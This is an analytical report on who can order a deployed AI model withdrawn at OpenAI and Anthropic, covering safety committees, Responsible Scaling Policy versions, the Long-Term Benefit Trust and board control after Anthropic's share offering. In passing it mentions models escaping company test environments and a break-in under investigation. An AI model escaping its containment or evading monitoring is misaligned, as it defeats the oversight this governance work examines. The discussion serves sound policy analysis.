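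The appointment gave the committee a second technical specialist. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. He was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members took the problem, but he asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is hard to apply to the committee because its proceedings are confidential.

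Christiano's appointment also bears on a promise to the attorneys general. Within a year of the restructuring, which OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025, a second director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. When Not For Private Gain published its report in September 2026, OpenAI had not designated one, and the two directors it had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards. Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, which would not have met the requirement, but according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

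OpenAI has therefore met Delaware's condition as the state's Department of Justice summarises it, that at least two Foundation directors not be on the PBC's board. California's wording differs slightly, requiring "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means in office in October 2025, one of the existing directors had to give up a PBC seat, and none has. OpenAI seems to have read the promise this way at first, because it wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. If "current" instead means in office when the year ends, Christiano counts.

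The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, which is highly critical of the company, accepts that he does, but objects that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. Adding Christiano lowered the proportion of directors who serve on both but not their number, which moving an existing director would have reduced.

### Part-time directors and borrowed staff

Not For Private Gain's most serious criticism in September 2026 concerned the committee's capacity to oversee the PBC. The committee's members are all part-time directors, and the report found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them with that oversight. The Foundation had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but it had no chief executive. The campaign had already argued in 2025 that part-time directors could not realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees without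 full-time staff and outside experts.

OpenAI can reply that the committee doesn't need a large staff. In 2024 it promised the committee regular contact with its safety and security teams and briefings from management. Taylor, who chairs both boards, took a similar position at the Musk trial, indicating that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research and saying that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain found this worrying for an organisation with formal power over safety decisions. The answer is defensible if Taylor meant only that the PBC does the technical work. But a committee that relies on the PBC for nearly all its information may not find out what the PBC has missed or would prefer not to discuss.

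That information also depends on employees' willingness to speak. In a letter after their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues told the committee that people still at OpenAI had become afraid to raise concerns openly. One of those dismissed had earlier been discussing with board members limits on models that are difficult to monitor. Korbak and colleagues gave only their side of the dispute, but such fear would harm the committee more than most bodies, since it has few other ways of learning what is happening at the company.

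Under the California agreement, the PBC must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree about what is needed. So if the committee has no staff, the PBC's reluctance alone doesn't explain it. The Foundation's board may not have asked for any, or may have arranged help without announcing it. The agreement that governs this support is unpublished, which may be why the campaign called OpenAI only "potentially noncompliant" on resources.

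The overlap between the boards is harder to defend. Three of the committee's five members also have duties to the PBC, and the committee matters most when the mission conflicts with commercial success. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and allows the two to advance together, which is reasonable for a company whose goals are usually compatible. The agreements require annual training for directors on both boards, which may remind them of their duty to the mission but does not remove the conflict.

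Some of the financial interests would remain even if the boards were completely separate. The Foundation's stake in the PBC was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. The Foundation also holds a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the warrant could bias the committee towards speed in deployment decisions. Individual members may have interests too. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, D'Angelo holds equity in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the agreements. The rule that directors consider only the mission bars them from weighing these interests, but an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether the interests had influenced a vote.

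Pressure on the committee has increased since the summer. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation into the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from the company's test environments. In November the California Attorney General, whose office had negotiated the committee's powers, sued the PBC and the nonprofit Foundation, to which the committee belongs. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". These allegations concern research, not a public product.

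The same month, OpenAI began letting outsiders examine its safety work from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but many of them thought the programme fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors could still give the committee a second opinion on what management tells it. But they do not work for the committee, so they cannot replace staff whom its members could direct to investigate a particular model.

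### The first annual report

The California agreement requires the PBC to publish, at least once a year, a report demonstrating its progress towards the mission. OpenAI had not published one by September 2026, and there was no sign of one in early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The agreement sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026. But "at least annually" more naturally means within a year, which would make the report late.

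Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had exercised its authority, what staff and money it had, and how it had learned of safety incidents. It also asked whether the committee's contractual rights would survive an initial public offering, reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner. The agreement requires none of this, and a report about scientific discoveries and charitable grants might satisfy its wording. OpenAI could publish the September 2024 consent before the report to clarify whether the committee can withdraw a live model. The campaign has been asking it to do this since November 2025.

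## What can Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares the final decision on a model's risks with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), whereas at OpenAI the chief executive makes that decision. Their authority covers models already in use as well as new ones, and it comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risk from its models. Until February 2026, the policy committed the company to withdraw a dangerous model that it could not adequately safeguard. The two executives now decide whether to withdraw such a model.

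Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It covers only the most severe harms, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and none of its danger thresholds concerns cyberattacks. The Saturday attack on hospitals would therefore probably fall outside the policy, and the chief executive would have to rely on the ordinary authority of the job.

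### How a Risk Report leads to a decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers every model available to the public. It also covers any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either because it might act against people's intentions in a high-stakes setting or because it could automate research.

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. For each threat, they describe the evidence, the protections in place and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak arguments, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the report's misalignment assessment.

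The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting development or deployment plans. They then promptly send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The board and the LTBT have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other companies' models.

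Under this procedure, the two executives reconsider deployed models at least twice a year. Anthropic says the reports explain how it decided "whether to continue AI development and deployment", so the executives must justify keeping a model in service. OpenAI's six-monthly check requires no such decision. However, Anthropic's policy does not oblige the executives to withdraw a model if they find its risks unjustified. They could leave it in service, but they would have to report their finding, and at least 200 employees would see it unredacted, which would make inaction awkward.

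If a model's safeguards fail the week after a report, the next one could also be nearly six months away. Anthropic promises extra analyses between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but not when a live model's safeguards stop working. The executives could act immediately, but the policy does not require them even to discuss the failure.

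Outside review is unlikely to force a decision either. Anthropic must commission a review if a report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The reviewers have 30 days to publish their comments, but they cannot block anything, and the executives may already have acted on the report.

### If the two disagree

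The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. The most natural reading is that both must agree, because they make the determination jointly and the RSO's listed duties include approving deployment decisions. If so, either could block a new release.

If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) disagree about withdrawing a live model, however, they have made no decision and the model stays in service. The RSO could refuse to approve the next Risk Report, and Anthropic would eventually miss its own deadline for publishing one. But the policy does not require an approved report for a model to stay in service.

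The chief executive might also claim the right to make the final decision as head of the company, and nothing in the policy clearly rules this out. The RSO could reply that the policy assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation" to the RSO, and that these include what a joint decision means. The board would probably have to settle the dispute.

When Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026, Sharma advised investors to ask how the company would resolve disagreements among management, the board and the trust (*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, 2026). Sharma, who works on international AI standards, recommended that AI companies specify who can impose a pause and who can override it. Sharma also said companies should require anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain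 later".

### The Responsible Scaling Officer's position

Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was then chief technology officer. The current policy describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff", so it does not confirm that Kaplan still held the post in late 2026.

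Besides approving decisions, the RSO proposes changes to the policy, oversees how the company carries it out, makes sure the work has enough resources, and handles reports of noncompliance. The RSO also checks major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy. This could matter in a withdrawal, because Anthropic depends on Amazon to cut off access to Claude through Bedrock. When reviewing such a contract, the RSO could press for a term requiring the partner to act quickly.

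The RSO can do very little alone. The RSO can declare that a Risk Report's public version leaves out too much, which triggers an outside review if the report covers a model past the research threshold. An earlier version of the policy also let the RSO order full testing of a model, and limit further training when a model was just below a danger threshold. Neither version lets the RSO withdraw a live model without the chief executive.

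The policy also does not specify who appoints, supervises or can dismiss the RSO. It protects employees from retaliation for reporting noncompliance, but this protection might not cover an RSO who refuses to approve a model, because that is not reporting noncompliance. If the RSO reports to the chief executive, as senior staff usually do, the chief executive may be able to replace the RSO, even though the policy requires both to agree.

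A co-founder would be harder to dismiss quietly than an ordinary compliance officer, which may protect the RSO better than any clause. But a co-founder presumably has a large financial interest in the company, and a chief science officer probably helped develop the models under review.

### The earlier pledge to withdraw a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, set out the safeguards required at different levels of dangerous capability. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which guard against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by most attackers other than states. Anthropic tested existing models as well as new ones, so it could discover that a live model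 needed protections it lacked.

If Anthropic could not provide those protections immediately, the chief executive and the RSO could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. The company might block some of the model's responses, switch to a weaker model for certain subjects, or make automated monitoring more sensitive. If several measures were safe enough, it would choose the ones that affected customers least.

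Anthropic committed to "de-deploy the model" if no interim measure was adequate, and to replace it with one below the danger level. The original could return to service once the ASL-3 protections were ready.

The pledge specified what would happen but didn't name who would give the order. Presumably the chief executive and the RSO would also have judged whether interim measures were adequate, so they could have kept a model online by concluding that they were. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to go beyond interim measures. Even so, employees and outsiders could have held the company to a fixed rule, and the executives would have had to explain why it did not apply.

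In the same version, Anthropic promised to run exercises and to develop procedures for severe jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards), including "restricting access in safety emergencies that cannot otherwise be mitigated". These procedures were for deployed models generally, including those below ASL-3, so they could have covered the attack on hospitals.

### What version 3 kept and dropped

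Anthropic replaced this text with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, dropping its pledge to de-deploy and its promises to prepare for emergency restrictions and to run exercises. It also dropped its commitment to pause training if a model under development needed security that the company had not yet put in place.

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. But in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet even its unconditional commitments. The old pledge addressed exactly this situation for live models.

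Some of the changes improved oversight of live models. Anthropic had to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards only once a year under version 2.2, while Risk Reports now cover all public models at least every six months. But the timing of notice to the board and the trust became less strict, because the executives used to share a decision to deploy before going ahead and now share it promptly after approving a report.

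Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. In one, Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, all competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections. "Delay" fits a model awaiting release, but only a generous reading would extend it to withdrawing a deployed one.

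After readers commented on version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) clarified in its log of changes that under version 3.1, of 2 April, it remained free to pause development whenever it considered this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. The current text adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer. Anthropic said this had been true all along. The chief executive therefore doesn't need a specific clause to withdraw a model, but employees who want a model withdrawn can't cite a clause that requires it.

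Anthropic may still have emergency procedures in other documents, since it covers its legal obligations separately. In June 2026, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, and it disabled two models for every customer. This showed that the company was technically able to withdraw a model, but not how it would decide to do so without a government order.

### Why Anthropic loosened its commitments

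Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The overall risk might then increase. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do.

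Williams and Freund describe two further reasons. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to do so. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the highest security standards were not yet achievable.

Critics objected that Anthropic had let people believe it was bound. Version 2.2 opened by calling the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it had to. The critics argued that the company benefited from the promise while it was easy to keep and dropped it when it might become hard to keep, so people should trust its new promises less.

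The main reply is that the old commitment was always conditional. The original 2023 policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened it in a footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund accept that the company failed to correct the impression that its commitment was binding, but they largely agree with its reasons for the change. They already doubted that it would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

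The footnote shows that Anthropic did not break an absolute promise. It is a weaker defense against complaints from people who relied on the policy's opening words, especially since Anthropic knew how they were interpreting those words.

Competition is also a stronger argument against pausing training than against withdrawing a model. A company that stops training may fall permanently behind, while one that replaces a live model with an older version for a few weeks loses revenue and some customers but can continue its research. Anthropic could answer that revenue pays for the research and that customers might move to a rival's less safe model. These are good reasons to narrow the de-deployment pledge, perhaps to models whose protections have clearly failed, but they do not fully explain why Anthropic removed it.

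The chief executive and the RSO also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. The two officers can therefore propose looser rules for their own decisions, but they cannot adopt them without the board's approval.

### The decisions of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which it defines partly as a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had reached the threshold, though it was uncertain. Under version 2.2 of the policy, a model at the closest equivalent level would have needed security that could protect its weights from states. The current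 policy only recommends this security to the industry as a whole.

Twenty days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described voluntary steps Anthropic was taking to slow down, three of which directly concerned its models.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Amodei explained that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security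 progress by January".

The company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also adopted an experimental waiting period of 14 days between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research that aims to make future models more capable, as Lotz (2026) explained in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

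None of these decisions withdrew a deployed model. The first postponed the training of a model that nobody was using yet. The second delayed only general releases, so Anthropic could presumably still offer a new model to selected customers. The two-week waiting period comes closest to affecting a live model, because staff might already be using the new model for other work, but it postpones one use without ending any existing ones.

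Amodei announced the decisions but did not clearly say who made them. The essay says only "we recently decided" about the training delay. The RSP gives the chief executive and the RSO authority over development and deployment plans, so they probably made the decisions together. They may also have consulted the board, especially since Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks.

The decisions show that management will slow down without a fixed rule forcing it to, but it is hard to tell how much progress Anthropic gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research was continuing.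 The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks in Lifland's model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay was just a natural gap between large runs, which an outsider could not rule out.

Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The delay is therefore weak evidence of what the executives would do if a safety decision were expensive, as withdrawing a popular model would be.

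Amodei still rejected a halt to AI development but wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The essay will be tested sooner, in January, when management must decide whether security and alignment are good enough to begin the delayed run. Anthropic also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

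## What can Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust do?

Anthropic's board can order a live model withdrawn, because the company's executives answer to it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has no stated power to do so. Its trustees choose directors, receive briefings, can ask for outside reviews and must approve certain Risk Reports. To get a model taken offline, they have to persuade the board or change its membership. The founders have been able to obstruct a change of membership since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026.

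### The trustees

The trust has five seats. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a stated purpose rather than particular beneficiaries. That purpose, like the company's own, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Anthropic chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the sitting trustees have chosen new ones, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, as Morley and colleagues explain. Terms last one year. Anthropic says trustees own no shares in the company and receive pay only for their time.

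Four people held seats when the company filed for its share offering, as listed by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in summer 2026
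- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October 2026

The fifth trustee seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, took it in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even if the trustee can't own shares, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that the trustees lack independence.

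None of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety. One of the original five, Paul Christiano, had, and he now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Shah is the only original trustee still serving.

### Electing directors

The trust's main power comes from Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets the trust elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At first the trust could elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

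By October 2026 the board had seven seats, four of which the trust had the right to fill, according to the seat-by-seat account in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

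The trust therefore had the right to choose a majority of the board, but it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so he would have had the deciding vote if those three had wanted to withdraw a model that summer and the other three had not. Narasimhan joined the board only in mid-April, so four directors chosen by the trust seem to have served together for a few weeks at most.

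### The trust's powers over models

The trust's powers over models come mostly from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to Anthropic, version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, added or formalised the first three powers in this list.

- **Briefings:** Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly.
- **Requesting a review:** The trustees may request an external review of a Risk Report.
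- **Approving the reviewers:** Anthropic selects the external reviewers, and the trustees must approve its selection. This makes it harder for the company to pick people likely to agree with it.
- **Approving some Risk Reports:** The board and the trust must both approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already pose.
- **Advance notice:** Anthropic must tell the trust before it takes certain major actions. Examples given by loops are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares.
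- **Advice and comment:** The trustees advise the board and management on important decisions. They also wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year.

The power to approve some Risk Reports comes closest to a power over a live model. When a model's safeguards fail, management may well argue for keeping it in service because attackers could switch to a competitor's model. If the next Risk Report relied heavily on that argument, the trustees could refuse to approve it.

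But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who jointly decide whether a report is adequate, could base their case on other grounds, such as the model's benefits to hospitals and schools. A refusal by the trustees, like one by the RSO, would not require the company to take the model offline.

None of these powers lets the trustees order a model offline. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the company's share-offering documents expressly deny them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. As early as 2023, Anthropic expected the trust to focus mainly on extreme events and long-range issues, such as whether the company's leaders had good reasons to test future models carefully.

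A Wall Street Journal article, republished in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust can block important decisions. It appeared four days before Anthropic made the trust agreement public. The description is fair if it refers to rejecting certain Risk Reports, or to electing directors who then block something. It doesn't mean the trustees can overrule a decision to keep a model running.

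### The board and its safety and risk committee

The board's general authority over the company lets it withdraw a model without a special clause. If all seven directors attend, a withdrawal needs four votes.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in late October were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust elected both to the board. With two members, the committee can act only if both agree, but they can also confer within minutes.

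According to Sharma's summary of the offering documents, the committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. This describes a weaker role than OpenAI's agreement with California does, which lets OpenAI's committee require safety measures. Nothing in the public description suggests that Anthropic's board has given its committee the power to order a withdrawal, though the board could have done so.

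The documents mostly describe the committee's oversight as covering work on releases. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use. This review would have caught the Saturday attack on hospitals only if the team had foreseen it.

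Neither committee member is an AI specialist, but Narasimhan runs a company in an industry that sometimes has to recall products people depend on. That experience is closer to withdrawing a deployed model than what most directors have done. If the committee can't order a withdrawal, its members can still press for an urgent meeting of the full board.

### What the share offering changed

Anthropic filed for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It sold the shares for $83 each, and they opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company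 in the biggest IPO*, 2026).

The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also provided for a single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of every director the trust does not choose, and issuing more stock cannot reduce that percentage. Without this share, the founders would have lost control of these votes, since Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

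The founders can use the Class F share as a block only if most of them agree on how to vote it. Otherwise, Lichtenberg explains, its votes follow the split among the Class A shares. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

The offering also put a condition on the trust's majority. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the trust elects three directors by itself and the other shareholders elect three, with the founders' share deciding the result. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee.

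The founders were expected to control that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on it, but exempts a "controlled company", where a single holder or group elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board, and the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on the committee. The trust's voting power has therefore made it easier for a founder to help decide who fills the seat that the trust's majority depends on.

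If the trust's three directors want to withdraw a live model and the founders' three oppose it, the seventh director has the deciding vote. Neither side can easily remove that director for voting against it. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is tied. The chief executive broke ties under the earlier charter. Even without such a rule, a tie would leave the model in service.

### How long the indirect route could take

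Suppose the attack on hospitals involves Claude. The chief executive and the RSO decide on Saturday to leave the model in service, and the trustees would disagree if they knew. The times below are estimates, since nobody has tried this.

If executives decide on a Saturday morning to leave a model running, the trustees must find out before they can act. This takes an hour if a director or employee calls Shah. Otherwise, the trustees may hear from the news or at their next briefing. Executives must promptly inform the trust of decisions on Risk Reports, but that duty doesn't cover a decision like this one.

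Next, the four trustees have to agree. They have other work, and two run large organisations, so arranging a call and reviewing the evidence might take a day. They could also split evenly while the fifth seat is empty.

The trustees would then telephone the directors they elected. They can't give these directors orders, because directors have to use their own judgement about the company's interests, but a director will probably listen carefully to someone who can end their term. If the three directors agree with the trustees and the seventh joins them, the board could meet by telephone and order a withdrawal on Sunday. The trustees would not have replaced anyone, and the directors could have done the same without them.

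The route becomes much slower if the trust's own directors want to leave the model in service. The trust could remove them quickly, perhaps in a day, because it holds the only share in its class and presumably doesn't have to call a meeting of other shareholders. Replacing them is harder. After Kreps resigned in May, the trustees left the seat empty for more than four months. They would surely move faster in an emergency, but a new director would want legal advice before voting to take the company's main product offline. One to three weeks seems optimistic but possible. Removing directors without replacing them would leave the founders' directors in the majority.

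After replacing all three, the trustees would still need a fourth vote. They could not get it if the seventh director opposed them and the nominating committee refused to remove that person. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees would have to go through the effort of removing directors and "may not be able to remove a majority".

If they did assemble four votes, the new board could instruct the chief executive the same day. If the chief executive refused, the board could appoint someone else, which might take a few more days. If dismissed as chief executive, Dario Amodei could remain a director, because the founders' votes control that seat, and he would presumably still have a say in how the founders vote. Staff and investors might also resist his dismissal. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back four days later (Stokel-Walker,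 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Directors who already agree could therefore withdraw a model over a weekend. If the trustees had to replace their directors first, the withdrawal would take weeks, and by then the company would probably have repaired the safeguards, or the attackers would have done most of the damage. In that case, determined founders could also prevent the withdrawal altogether.

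Changing directors could become even slower after the founders leave. Once the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Delaware law ordinarily lets shareholders remove directors of such a board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. If the trust's charter right to remove directors does not survive that change, the trust might have to wait years to replace a director over a disagreement about a model.

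### Who can change the trust or enforce it

In 2023, Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's lawyers, described three ways to amend it. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise over time.

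Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", needed because the trust was an experiment and might go wrong. Critics saw it as the trust's main weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. It argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

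The 2026 filing answers part of this objection, since the trust agreement is now public and ordinary investors have too few votes to act against the founders. It also shifts the concern to people inside the company. Anthropic provided for another special class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the co-founders, which has no economic value and carries votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

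A vote to reduce the trustees' powers probably couldn't stop a withdrawal in time, because organising it among thousands of employees would take weeks. The threat of a vote may still influence the trustees, who could lose some of their powers afterwards if they forced a withdrawal that the founders and most of the staff thought foolish.

Outsiders can do little in court if the trustees fail to act. To enforce the trust agreement, investors must together hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power, have held it continuously for a year, and keep it until the case ends. Sharma explains that the calculation leaves out the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. If voting stock makes up most of the company, 10% of it was worth between $75 billion and $150 billion at the offer price. An investor who first bought shares at the listing could not qualify before November 2027.

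The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each enforce the agreement without meeting this test. In practice, the founders and the company are most able to take the trustees to court, while the general public, for whose benefit the trust exists, cannot do so.

Suing the directors is cheaper. Now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders with a $2 million stake can sue over how the board balances profit against the public benefit, though Delaware law makes such a case hard to win.

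### Protection from investors, and from the founders

The structure protects a costly safety decision from investors well. If Anthropic withdrew its most popular model for a month and its shares fell by a third, holders of Class A shares could sell, complain or sue, but they could not replace a single director. Anthropic warns in the filing that buyers of these shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. Amazon and Google have even less voting power, because strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which ordinarily carry no votes.

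For now, the founders' share provides most of that protection. The trust will matter more after the founders have gone, because it will still choose directors when investors could otherwise take over the board. Its trustees also have no shares to lose, which is rare among people with power over a company of this size.

The structure offers much less protection if the founders want to keep a dangerous model online, which is when the trust is most needed. They hold the chief executive's job, control three seats on the board and can probably prevent the trust from changing a fourth. Supporters can reply that the founders are the people at Anthropic most committed to safety, and the delay to training that Dario Amodei announced in November is some evidence for this. But Amodei wanted that delay, so it didn't test the trust, which exists partly to check the chief executive.

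Many employees joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and they might vote with trustees who wanted a model withdrawn. But they may also own stock whose price would fall if the model were withdrawn, which could lead them to vote against the trustees.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support this. Expertise in health, national security, economics and astrophysics helps them judge how AI might affect the world, but not whether a classifier has failed. The long vacancies also suggest that the trust works slowly.

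The trustees' lack of AI expertise is probably a smaller problem in an emergency than their distance from the people who can switch the model off. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and has made more urgent decisions with incomplete information than most AI researchers. Stubbs has spent decades assessing difficult evidence and advises the US government on defence and technology. Trustees can also get technical advice from outside reviewers, though reviews take weeks.

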